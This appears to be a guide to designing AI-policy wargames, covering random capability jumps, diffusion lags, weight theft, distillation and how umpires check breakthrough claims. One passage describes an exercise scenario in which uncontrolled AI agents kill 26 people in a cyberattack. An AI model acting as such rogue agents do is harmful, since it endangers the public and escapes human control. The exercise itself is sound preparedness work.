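In a heavy-tailed result table, most successes bring an ordinary advance and a few bring an enormous one. Large dice pools almost never produce extreme results, and this kind of table corrects that.

Designers can use AI Impacts' figures to estimate how large the rare result should be. Large, clear jumps made up 1.4% of new data points on average but 14% of total progress. In a single trend, both figures would hold if a jump were worth about 12 ordinary advances. In trends with at least one such jump, the figures are 4.9% and 38%, which also give about 12. These averages combine explosives, bridges and ships, so they are only a starting point for AI.

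In a simple version, a company rolls percentage dice (1 to 100) after each successful project. It advances 12 steps on a 100 and one step on any other roll. If a step is 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index, the normal gain in three months, a 12-step jump equals 42 points, or three years of progress.

How often jumps occur then depends on the number of successful projects in a session. With 24, at least one jump occurs in 21% of sessions. If the large result also covers 96 to 99, that rises to 71%. Adding companies makes jumps more common even if nobody's research has improved, so the designer should set the odds for the whole session first and then divide them among the expected rolls. The odds per turn also have to change with the length of the turn.

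Even if players know these odds, they can't predict when a jump will come. The table is therefore useful for testing whether a government keeps resources in reserve, but the jumps may seem arbitrary. A company could gain three years from a minor project while a rival with a better plan gains three months. The result is still random even if the umpire explains the breakthrough. Delaying its benefits by a turn at least gives the other players time to respond.

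Rare jumps are also hard for analysts to study. With a 1% chance per project and 24 successful projects a session, there is a 30% chance that five sessions contain no jump at all. Analysts can instead force a jump in some sessions, leave it out of others, and compare how players behave. This would show how players respond to a jump, while the estimate of how often jumps happen would come from outside the game.

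### Secret thresholds and stored research

The umpire can tie a capability jump to earlier progress by setting a secret threshold. Before play, the umpire draws a card that shows level 4, 6, 8 or 10 and seals it in an envelope. When the first company reaches that level, its AI can do most of the company's research, and the pace of research doubles. Players can check the card afterward to confirm that the umpire didn't move the threshold to help a losing team.

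If the four cards are equally likely, there is a 25% chance that the threshold is level 4. If nothing happens there, the chance rises to 33% at level 6, then 50% at level 8 and 100% at level 10. Players therefore know that the danger is growing but not which level will set off the jump.

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can cross a threshold of this kind. Early airplanes got faster each year but couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Grace argues that someone following trends in rocketry could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to go that far.

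A game can give players the same chance to predict a jump. A government might use an action to test a company's AI, and the umpire would say whether the threshold is more than two levels away. Without clues like this, players may treat crossing the threshold as a random event, even though it depends on their research.

The rule can also exaggerate racing. If only the first company to reach level 4 gets the doubled pace, players have a strong reason to rush, so a race in the game is little evidence of how real companies would behave. Giving the benefit to every company that reaches level 4 weakens that incentive. Players who saw the cards in an earlier session may still rush to level 4, so the designer should change the deck between sessions.

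To represent hidden advances, a designer can let companies store research successes. A company might secretly make one advance in each of three turns, then apply all three in a single training run. Its rivals would see a three-level jump even though the research was steady. This resembles gw's explanation of OpenAI's falling loss, except that OpenAI's backlog may have come from trouble with training rather than a plan.

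The company's players decide when such a jump happens, and rivals can foresee it only by spying or negotiating inspections. If storing research costs nothing, every company will hide everything until the last turn, so a company that delays a product should lose the income from it in the meantime. The umpire also needs to keep a private record of each success and its turn, so that a company can't later invent a stored breakthrough.

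### Jumps declared by the umpire

An umpire can also announce a jump. This requires no extra rules and allows breakthroughs that aren't in any table. Because the jump depends on the umpire's judgment, players can foresee it only by guessing what the umpire thinks. They may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the umpire announced it because the story had become dull or one side was winning too easily.

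The umpire can reduce this problem by separating the timing of the jump from its content. Before play, a die roll determines whether a jump will occur and in which turn. When that turn comes, the umpire chooses a breakthrough that fits the companies' research so far. The umpire should also record the jump's size in years of progress at the pace before the jump, so that jumps can be compared across sessions.

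If no company has done research that could lead to a breakthrough, the umpire has to cancel the jump or give it to a company outside the game. Canceling is better for a game about research strategy, while an outside company works well for a game about how governments handle surprise.

### Starting after the jump

The AI Futures Project opens its exercise with a superhuman coder already built, so it doesn't have to decide when that jump occurs. The project thinks a government is unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone builds an automated research engineer. It also thinks it unlikely that any leading company will soon have security good enough to stop China from stealing its AI. It expects major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027, and starting there gives players more of the four-hour session for those moves.

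Kwa's exercise at METR also begins with AIs that don't yet exist, and RAND scripts its breakthroughs. In all three cases, the organizers can study how people respond without deciding how likely the jump is. They also avoid spending most of a session waiting for a jump that never comes.

But the AI Futures exercise can't show whether a government would have noticed the warning signs or whether a company would have told anyone what it was building. It also can't test whether better security would have kept the AI from China, because the theft has already happened. If every group ends up in a race, the exercise can't show whether an agreement a year earlier could have prevented the race.

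The outcomes also depend on the starting scenario, in which both countries already have a superhuman coder. The project reports cyberattacks in every session, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few. Suppose the starting scenario has a 30% chance of arising and war follows in 10% of sessions. Even if players behave exactly as real leaders would, the scenario adds only 3 percentage points to the overall chance of war.

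An analyst could test how much the opening matters by starting some groups two turns earlier, before the coder exists and the theft happens. Groups that prevent neither would reach roughly the usual starting position, but with promises, grudges and security budgets from their own play. If they then behave like groups that started after the jump, the earlier turns matter little and the shorter exercise is enough. Otherwise, the standard opening leaves out decisions that affect the crisis.

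## How rivals copy and catch up

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins with a model already stolen. In most games, the umpire has to decide during play when one company's advance reaches the others. The time a follower needs to match the leader's capability, called the diffusion lag, depends on how the advance spreads.

### What the follower gets

| Channel | What passes to the follower | What the follower still needs |
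|---|---|---|
| Publication | The method | Staff, data and chips to rebuild the result |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that it can be done | Its own research, and everything above |
| Hired staff | The methods and know-how they remember | Data, chips and the rest of a team |
| Open weights | The finished model | Chips to run it, and a method for building the next one |
| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | Selected skills | Access to the stronger model, a model of its own and chips to train it |
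| Theft | Weights, methods or both | Chips, and whatever the thief didn't take |

Weights let a follower use the leader's model right away. A method takes longer to put to use, but the follower can improve on it. Knowing only that something is possible just keeps a follower from giving up or chasing a dead end, but that can still help a lot. In the dice game where one technology card in four is secretly a dead end, a company with three dice has a 72% chance of success. A rival's success shows that the card is not a dead end, which raises the chance to 96% even if the company doesn't know how the rival did it. A leader therefore has a reason to hide the existence of a breakthrough as well as its details.

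In Rio Grande Games' *Beyond the Sun* (2020), a board game about space exploration, the first faction to research a new technology chooses which one it will be, and the other factions can then research it too.

In Intelligence Rising, teams do research in public or in secret, and a published breakthrough lets the other teams follow. The facilitator can produce the same effect by introducing an independent discovery. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when all research is public, the companies almost always race to advance as fast as they can.

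Companies in the game also poach each other's researchers. If one unit of talent moves from a company with six to a company with three, the first company's chance of completing a project falls from 91% to 87% and the second's rises from 70% to 80%, assuming one success is enough. All researchers count the same in the talent rolls, but someone who worked on the breakthrough knows how it was done, so a designer could give the new employer a bonus on that technology.

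Governments and companies steal research as well. Some players running China have bribed Chinese nationals at Western companies for secrets. Teams more often use cyber power, and dice decide whether the theft succeeds. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often leads in research while the other leads in cyber power. Theft can then succeed even if the defenders have pooled their cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the stolen secrets to model weights, but a game that doesn't distinguish weights from methods can't show why a thief might prefer one to the other.

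### Several winners on the last turn

In Intelligence Rising, two or more teams often reached the final technology on the last turn. Each team then rolled separately for the safety of its system, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three. Under this rule, helping a rival catch up raises the risk for everyone.

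Long turns may partly explain the frequent ties. All teams' moves take effect together at the end of a two-year turn, so a company that is a year behind can finish at the same time as the leader. The dice also make ties likely. If two companies each roll three dice for the final technology and at least one succeeds, both succeed 54% of the time. With three-month turns, the leader might have the technology to itself for several turns, and the other players would have to decide whether to negotiate, attack or copy it.

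Separate safety rolls make sense for systems that companies built independently, but less so after a theft of weights, because both sides then have the same model and probably the same flaws. The umpire could roll once for the shared model, which keeps the chance of a good ending at 70%. If the thief retrains the model, the umpire could roll again for those changes. If the changes have a 90% chance of being safe, the overall chance of a good ending is 63%.

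A game may need to give a follower that copies a method worse odds on its safety roll than the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a team may keep its safety research private because publishing it could reveal how to build more capable AI. The follower would then have the dangerous part of the leader's work without the precautions.

### A fixed lag or a discount

The simplest catch-up rule is a fixed diffusion lag, in which the follower has today what the leader had a set number of months ago. The umpire needs only a record of the leader's past levels. But the same lag represents a much larger gap when research speeds up:

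gap in today's progress = lag × leader's pace relative to today

A six-month lag at ten times today's pace equals five years of progress at today's pace.

| Diffusion lag | Gap at today's pace | At twice today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 1.2 years | 5.8 years |

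The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so five years of progress at that rate is about 70 points. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126 in Epoch AI's data from May 2026, 48 points below the record Claude Fable 5.2 set in November. A government player who hears "they're only six months behind us" could therefore badly misjudge the balance of power.

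The lag might not stay at six months. If the follower's research and the leader's both sped up tenfold, the gap might stay at six months of today's progress, which the leader would cover in 18 days. AI workers can speed up the work of reproducing a method, but they can do little to shorten the time it takes to build a data center. A designer could therefore split the lag into a part that speeds up and a part that doesn't. If three of the six months are a training run that nobody can shorten and the other three are research that goes ten times as fast, the new lag is 3.3 months. In that time, a leader moving at ten times today's pace makes 2.75 years of today's progress.

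A follower's discount lowers the price of an advance that another player has already made. *Antike Rules* (Gerdts, 2006) includes one in a board game about ancient civilizations. The first nation to acquire an advance pays 7 gold for a basic one, such as sailing, or 10 for a secondary one, such as navigation. Later nations pay 3 gold for a basic advance and 5 for a secondary one. In the rulebook's example, a nation wants navigation, which no one has, and must first buy sailing, which others do have. It pays 3 + 10 = 13 gold. It would pay 17 if it were first to both advances, and 8 if other nations already had both.

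In an AI game, the discount determines how much research a follower needs to keep up:

effort needed to keep pace = (1 − discount) × leader's effort

With a 50% discount, a company that puts in half the leader's effort can stay just behind. A company that puts in 40% of the leader's effort completes eight levels while the leader completes ten. Without the discount, it would complete four.

A discount usually suits player-run companies better than a fixed lag, because a follower still has to choose research over other uses of its money and staff. Under a fixed lag, a company gets every advance on schedule even if it does nothing, which is convenient for companies that nobody is playing, such as a background developer of open models.

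Discounts can also make players wait for someone else to go first. Paradox Interactive, the publisher of the computer game Europa Universalis IV, cut a bonus for having more advanced neighbors from 5% to 2% because holding back on technology had been too attractive. In Antike, the first nation to develop an advance receives a scholar, which counts toward victory, so leading is worth the higher price. An AI game could reward the leader with extra income from customers until a rival catches up.

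A designer can combine the two rules by making the lag depend on the follower. Paradox Interactive described such a system for *Victoria 3*, a computer game about the nineteenth century, before its release. Inventions from elsewhere spread to each country automatically, but faster to countries with higher literacy. A country can direct only a limited amount of research at a technology of its choice. Any research capacity above that limit only speeds up the spread, so it helps the country catch up but can't put it ahead. The developers expected even advanced countries to get about 60% of their technologies at least partly in this way. An AI game could replace literacy with chips for experiments, so that a company with half as many chips waits twice as long.

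### Stolen weights without the chips

A rival that steals the leader's weights matches the leader's capability on the day of the theft. If the rival has fewer chips, it immediately starts to fall behind again, because AI workers and their experiments both need chips.

Suppose the leader is moving at ten times today's pace and the thief is six months behind, a gap equal to five years of progress at today's pace. The thief steals the leader's latest model but has only a tenth of its compute. It can run a tenth as many AI workers and a tenth as many experiments, so it moves at about today's pace. Six months later, the leader has made five more years of progress and the thief has made six months. The gap is now 4.5 years, so the theft's benefit has nearly disappeared.

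The thief does better if large research teams duplicate much of their own work. If the pace of research rises only with the square root of effort, the thief moves at about three times today's pace, and the gap after six months is 3.4 years. In either case, the leader is far ahead again within two turns of three months each.

A tenfold difference in compute is realistic for some companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A government player could narrow the difference by giving one company the use of other companies' chips. This should use up one of the player's actions and slow the companies that lose the chips.

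The umpire also has to decide whether a successful hack provides one copy or lasting access. In the example with pace proportional to compute, a thief who steals the newest model every three months is never more than 2.25 years behind. Stealing methods can reduce the work needed for the thief's own research for a long time, so it fits the follower's discount, but it doesn't provide a working model. A player planning an operation should have to choose between stealing a model and stealing methods. A thief who is short of chips might prefer a method for training models with less compute.

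China's bargaining position in the AI Futures exercise may be strongest near the start, because stolen weights lose their value quickly. In a session discussed in *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, one AI with nearly half the world's compute was at one point far ahead of the rest. A commenter on that session thought China's situation was "pretty rough" and wanted to try again and push more aggressively for an early deal.

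### Distillation as a move

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation of distillation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query to an American model.

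According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A game could therefore let a company spend an action and some training chips to distill one ability, such as coding. That ability could rise to at most one level below the copied model's, so distillation alone would never put the company in the lead.

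The move should work only if the rival can get answers from the leader's model. Each time the leader finishes a model, its player must then choose between selling access, which brings in money but lets rivals learn from the answers, and keeping the model private. A leader could also try to detect and block suspicious customers, with a die roll to decide whether a rival gets through. A thief can take even a model that the leader has kept private.

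American and Chinese companies should both be able to build on the other side's models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. A game in which only China copies would leave this out and give American start-ups too few options.

### Setting the lag from current evidence

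Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* lists newer results for specific abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar comparison by the UK government's AI institute.

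| Ability | Lag of open models behind closed ones | Measured by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 months (7 index points) | Epoch AI | October 2025 |
| General | 4 months (8 index points) | Epoch AI | May 2026 |
| Cyber | 4–7 months | UK institute | August 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI | September 2026 |
| Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI | October 2026 |

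The two kinds of comparison overlap, because the highest-scoring open model in Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6, came from the Chinese company Moonshot. China's general lag in early 2026 was therefore probably near the short end of its range. A lag of four to seven months is one or two turns in a game with three-month turns. In a game with two-year turns, it's less than a third of a turn, so the designer might simply let followers catch up by the next turn.

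A designer should use either months or points throughout. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, the 8-point gap in the table would take about seven months to close, not four. The rate over a short period can differ from the average, and new models raise the best score in steps.

The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be a better guide to what a follower's AI can do. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published for it, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. An umpire could announce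 a follower's score on public tests and keep its true level secret.

Gaps in test scores are harder to use. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, but an umpire can't tell from that how many turns China needs to catch up. All these estimates also compare models that outsiders can test. If the leader has kept a better model to itself for three months, the real lag is three months longer.

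The measured lag already includes the effects of copying, so a designer who sets China's lag at seven months and then lets distillation shorten it counts distillation twice. The base lag should be the lag without distillation, but nobody knows how long that is. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic, which competes with those developers and wants tighter export controls, credits their talent and their use of loopholes in the controls as well as distillation.

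An analyst can test both views by running two sets of games. With distillation, China might trail by 7 months in both sets. If the American players block distillation, the lag might grow to 14 months in the first set but only 8 in the second. A policy that helps the United States only in the first set depends on the official being right.

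## Checking players' claims of technical breakthroughs

Umpires can apply rules for copying an advance only if they know that the leader really has it. Suppose a company's player says, "Our new training method needs a tenth of the compute," and the rules don't cover training methods. The umpire has to decide whether this is true in the game. If the company then announces the method, the other players must decide for themselves whether to believe it, since the company may be lying or mistaken.

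The umpire should rule in private before anyone announces anything, so that the company's player can choose to publish the result, hide it or exaggerate it. If the umpire rules aloud, every rival learns the true result without having to spy.

### Ruling on an advance outside the rules

Published wargaming practice supplies parts of the procedure below. The rest is our own synthesis.

| Step | What the umpire does | Origin |
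|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate | Turns the claim into a change in something the game measures | Ours |
| 2. Question | Asks how the advance works, what it uses up and how long it takes | Matrix games use arguments for and against; the questions on inputs and time are ours |
| 3. Check | Looks for missing prerequisites and physical limits | Ours |
| 4. Compare | Finds similar advances in the past | Ours |
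| 5. Set odds | Gets estimates from experts or players, then rolls | Matrix games and expert panels |
| 6. Offer partial success | Lets a roll produce a smaller version of the advance | Ours, adapted from graded dice tables |
| 7. Record | Writes down the assumptions and applies them to rivals too | Recorded assumptions are established practice; applying them to rivals is ours |

The umpire first needs to restate the claim so that it specifies what the method is being compared with. One real-world claim, from the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, is that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models match American capabilities from a few months earlier at a tenth of the cost. Part of such a saving is ordinary progress, because American companies could probably also have rebuilt their older models more cheaply by then.

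Suppose the player's new method is 10 times as efficient as the best one from six months ago. If ordinary research halves the compute needed every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues start from, six months of progress cuts it by a factor of 2.5. The new method is therefore only 4 times as efficient as today's best.

The umpire also has to ask which chips the method saves. In the earlier example based on OpenAI, a company with 100 chips uses 5 for final training runs, 45 for experiments and AI workers, and 50 for customers. If the method helps only with final training runs, the company can train the same model and free fewer than 4 chips. It would probably gain more by using all 5 to train a model that would otherwise have needed 20. The umpire can restate the claim as "From our next training run, each training chip does the work of four." Cheaper service for customers would be a separate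 claim.

A player who claims a breakthrough states its mechanism, the inputs and the time it will take. One sentence about the mechanism is enough, because few players could write a technical paper. For example, a player might say, "Our AI agents choose the training examples, so the model skips the ones that teach it nothing," and commit three units of researchers, some experiment chips and one three-month turn. In a matrix game, the other players would then argue against the claim. If the research is secret, an expert who isn't playing can do this instead, and might object that the agents will throw out rare examples that the model needs.

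**Prerequisites and limits.** The umpire compares the player's answers with the record of the game. The company needs agents good enough to choose examples, and researchers and chips that aren't busy elsewhere. Since a training run can take three months or more, a method discovered this turn can't produce a finished model until the next turn at the earliest.

The company may also have tested the method only on small models. Josephson's team found that the most valuable improvements tend to need large-scale tests. The umpire could let the company use the method on small models now and require a full-sized training run to confirm that it works on larger ones. The umpire should reject a claim outright only if it breaks a physical limit or contradicts the game's record, as when a company claims to have trained a model in a data center that China destroyed last turn.

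Based on past advances, efficiency ordinarily improves by a factor of 1.6 per three-month turn. A player who claims a factor of 4 in one turn is claiming about nine months of progress, which is a capability jump, so the odds should be low.

**Odds and partial success.** Talent dice can set the odds of a breakthrough and allow for partial success. The company rolls one die for each of its three units of researchers. The three dice produce one success on average, so each success can stand for one turn of ordinary progress. If the expert finds the mechanism convincing, the umpire could add a fourth die.

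| Successes | Chance with three dice | Chance with four dice | Compute needed, compared with today's best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 100% (no saving) |
| 1 | 44% | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 22% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 11% | 25% (the full claim) |

With three dice, the company has a 70% chance of getting something useful but only a 4% chance of getting everything it claimed. A good explanation nearly triples the chance of the full result, which rewards players who think about how their idea would work. If a panel of experts is available, it can set the odds of each result directly.

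Epstein describes a failure that the research organization CNA calls the hand wave. Umpires lose track of their assumptions, and events in the game then break its rules. CNA's remedy is to record the major assumptions. For this claim, the record might read: "Agents can choose training data. Three researchers, one turn, four dice. Two successes: 40% of the compute from the next run. Secret." A rival that later proposes the same method should get the same odds, or better ones if it has learned that the method works, but the umpire must not accidentally reveal that it works.

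The whole procedure might take ten minutes, so the umpire should save it for claims that could change who leads. The umpire can also accept the claim as a research project, continue the turn and answer the player at the start of the next one. The delay gives an expert time to think and is realistic, since real researchers also have to wait for their tests.

### A move that surprised the game master

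A player can surprise the umpire even with a technology on the tree. In the Intelligence Rising session where China attacked Alphabet, the difficult question was whether Alphabet could keep its research secret.

China had built up a large lead in cyber power. The US team responded by agreeing not to stop Alphabet from researching cyber weapons, even though this broke an international agreement the United States had led. Alphabet's player researched human-level decision-making instead. The player had wanted to keep this secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. When the problem came up, Alphabet had already committed its researchers, and the game master didn't let the player make the move secret. The US team had used both of its actions for the turn. One of its players had about two minutes to respond, and realized only afterward that the team could have tried ordering an invasion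 of Alphabet. China's attack then reduced Alphabet to a single unit of talent.

The game master wrote afterward that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project secret, since the company had more cyber capability than the US government. The game master thought dice should have decided whether it stayed secret, but the move had come as a surprise.

An opposed roll would have worked, but the result depends heavily on which team is trying to discover the project. Suppose Alphabet rolls three dice to hide it, and another team discovers it only by getting more successes. If the US government rolls two dice, it finds out 21% of the time. China spent 7 points of cyber power on its attack on Alphabet, and if it rolled seven dice, it would find out 71% of the time.

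An umpire can avoid part of this problem by asking "Public or secret?" before a team commits its researchers. If a move is still a surprise, a five-minute break does less harm than a ruling that decides the game. The break also helps the other players, who might otherwise have only seconds to respond to something a real government would discuss for days.

### Deciding whether to believe an announcement

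RAND's Two Moonshots exercise asks players to judge other people's claims. Predd and colleagues report that participants first learned of China's 12-month AGI program from US intelligence reports. The deadline implies the technical claim that $200 billion can produce AGI in a year. In the second turn, the American company claimed to have crossed the threshold to AGI. It wanted government support, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

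Across the six runs, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require an AI to perform every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others focus on its ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. Someone using the second kind of definition would probably think the government had much less time.

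Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. People could therefore accept the company's test result and still give the president opposite advice. In a summary of the exercises, Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that emerged, but verification won't settle disagreements about what a test result means.

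A designer who wants players to argue about evidence should define the breakthrough in the announcement, for example, "The model completes 90% of a set of month-long research projects." To study how governments handle an unclear claim, the designer can leave the definition out, as long as the analyst records which definition each player had in mind.

#### When the scenario settles the question

Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise don't have to judge whether a company's AI is as capable as it claims. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, they receive confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four runs argued about who was responsible before receiving that confirmation.

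The possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had attacked, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Some also looked for "no-regret" measures that would help in every case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

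Players who face an uncertain breakthrough claim can consider which responses make sense even if it is false. Improving the company's security and offering to test its model make sense whether or not it has built AGI. An emergency program to catch up with China makes sense only if the claim is probably true.

Fixing the capability changes what people can learn from an exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), on another RAND exercise, proposes better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread and earlier warning of biological threats, among other measures. These measures prepare for a danger that the participants accept as real. Two Moonshots is better for finding out what evidence a government would need before accepting that a danger exists.

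#### Giving players evidence

A game can make belief a matter of skill by letting players buy evidence. Suppose a government player thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's claim is true. The player spends an action on a test that a model passes 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The chance that the claim is true after a pass is:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

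If the model fails, the chance falls to 5%. Passing a second test with the same error rates would raise the chance from 66% to 90%, if the errors on the two tests are independent. The umpire rolls for each result in secret and tells only the player who paid for the test.

Passing a test that the company chose is much weaker evidence. If the company can prepare its model well enough to pass 70% of the time even when the claim is false, a pass raises the player's estimate that the claim is true from 30% to only 36%. Players should therefore ask who chose the test as well as what the score was.

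Governments can also track the inputs to a breakthrough. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. In a game, a player who has tracked a rival's chips could tell if the rival lacks the compute for the model it has announced. Tracking has to start before the rival makes its claim, so it should use an action early in the game, when players would often prefer to do something else.

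A company may be wrong about its own breakthrough. In 2025, a senior OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions had already been published, and GPT-5 had only located them, according to AIChief's *openai declares 80 year math problem conquered no kidding*. To allow honest mistakes, the umpire can give a company an imperfect result from its own first test. A player misled by that result sincerely believes the false claim, so rivals cannot expose it just by reading the player's face.

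### How long real checks take

Checking a discovery may take much less time than understanding it. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, on October 18, 2026. The next day, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It published both on October 26. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's new manuscripts "raw research data" and explains that it asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

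Claims announced together can take different amounts of time to verify. OpenAI announced a result in theoretical computer science and one in physics at the same time. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the computer science proof had also been checked in Lean, while experts including Nobel laureates in physics were still reviewing the physics result.

Lean checks only the statement someone has written in it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the conjecture in the title. A mistake here produces a true theorem that isn't the one people wanted. The formal statement can also be narrower than the announcement. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth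 four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it. OpenAI's accompanying papers make the broader claim that infinitely many such counterexamples exist. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published work on the equations of fluid motion narrowed the company's original claim. An umpire who restates a player's claim before ruling on it has to make the same comparison between the restatement and the original.

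Large batches of results give players a track record to judge by. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed OpenAI's results on 372 open problems four days after their release. Of these results, 42% had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, less than 1% of the batch, and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. However, four days is a short time to find mistakes in so much work. A game could keep a public list of each company's past claims and how they turned out, so that a company that bluffs early has trouble getting help later.

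People can disagree about who deserves credit for a correct proof. Lean had certified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof by the time the company announced it. But Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning about a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this.

Claims in biology take longer to check because no program can verify what an enzyme does. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents had found the system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. Within days, a researcher disputed how independent the discovery was, saying that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing its work with Claude and that the new finding matched it, according to The Irish Times'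 *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that the discovery was still controversial on October 8. In early October, the enzyme system's function was still unknown.

An umpire can use these cases to set separate delays for separate questions. The delays below are suggestions for a game with three-month turns.

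| Question | Real example | Time taken | Delay in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Local smoothing | One day | None |
| Does the method work at full scale? | A new training method | Three months or more for a large training run | At least one turn |
| What is the discovery good for? | The enzyme system | Unknown two weeks after the announcement | One to several turns, set by a die roll |
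| Who deserves the credit? | The enzyme system and Navier–Stokes | No fixed time | Until a player spends an action to investigate |

Most breakthrough claims in AI games are more like the training method than the proof. A claim to have built AGI is even harder to check, because people disagree about what would confirm it. The one day it took to check local smoothing is therefore close to the fastest check an umpire should allow. If the game rewards credit for discoveries, for example with soft power or money from investors, a rival could use an action to challenge a discovery even when it is real.

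### Does vetting suppress surprises?

Designers often run open-ended games to find possibilities they haven't thought of, and a procedure that compares every idea with past advances could filter out those possibilities. Epstein cites Downes-Martin's warning that methods which assume we already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights." For example, an umpire in 1940 who looked only at the history of explosives would have dismissed a nuclear bomb thousands of times as powerful as TNT, but a physicist could have explained how it might work.

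For this reason, past advances should set the starting odds but never rule out a claim. A strong mechanism should be able to outweigh them, adding much more than one die if the experts agree. Even with three dice, a claim like the one about training compute fully succeeds 4% of the time. If players make 20 such claims over a series of sessions, there is a 53% chance that at least one fully succeeds. With four dice, that chance is 91%.

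The umpire should also record the claims that fail. A list of everything players tried may be more useful to an analyst than the few ideas that happened to succeed. If a rejected claim seems important, the analyst can ask the group to replay the turn as though it had succeeded. The group can then explore the unexpected breakthrough without the analyst having to pretend it was likely.

If an umpire accepts every bold claim without scrutiny, the resulting surprises may have no bearing on the real world. If the record includes a mechanism, the resources used and the odds, a skeptical official can dispute a specific assumption instead of dismissing the whole result.

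Even with these rules, players who have to defend every idea for ten minutes may stop proposing unusual ones, especially if they know less about AI than the expert questioning them. Allowing partial success helps, because most attempts then achieve something. In a teaching game, the umpire can also skip most of the questions and give any plausible idea one quick roll. Close questioning is more justified in an analytical game, but the umpire should help the player find the strongest version of the idea before setting its odds.

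## Cyber, space and new weapons in military wargames

Military umpires were ruling on unproven technology long before anyone played a game about AI. Conventional wargames can draw on 200 years of historical analysis and operational research, according to Britain's *Influence Wargaming Handbook*, a guide to games about changing what people think and do. A designer can look up the chance that a certain missile destroys a certain vehicle, or use the ratio between two forces to estimate casualties and the speed of an advance, but there is no comparable table for cyberattacks on power grids.

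### Why loss tables don't transfer

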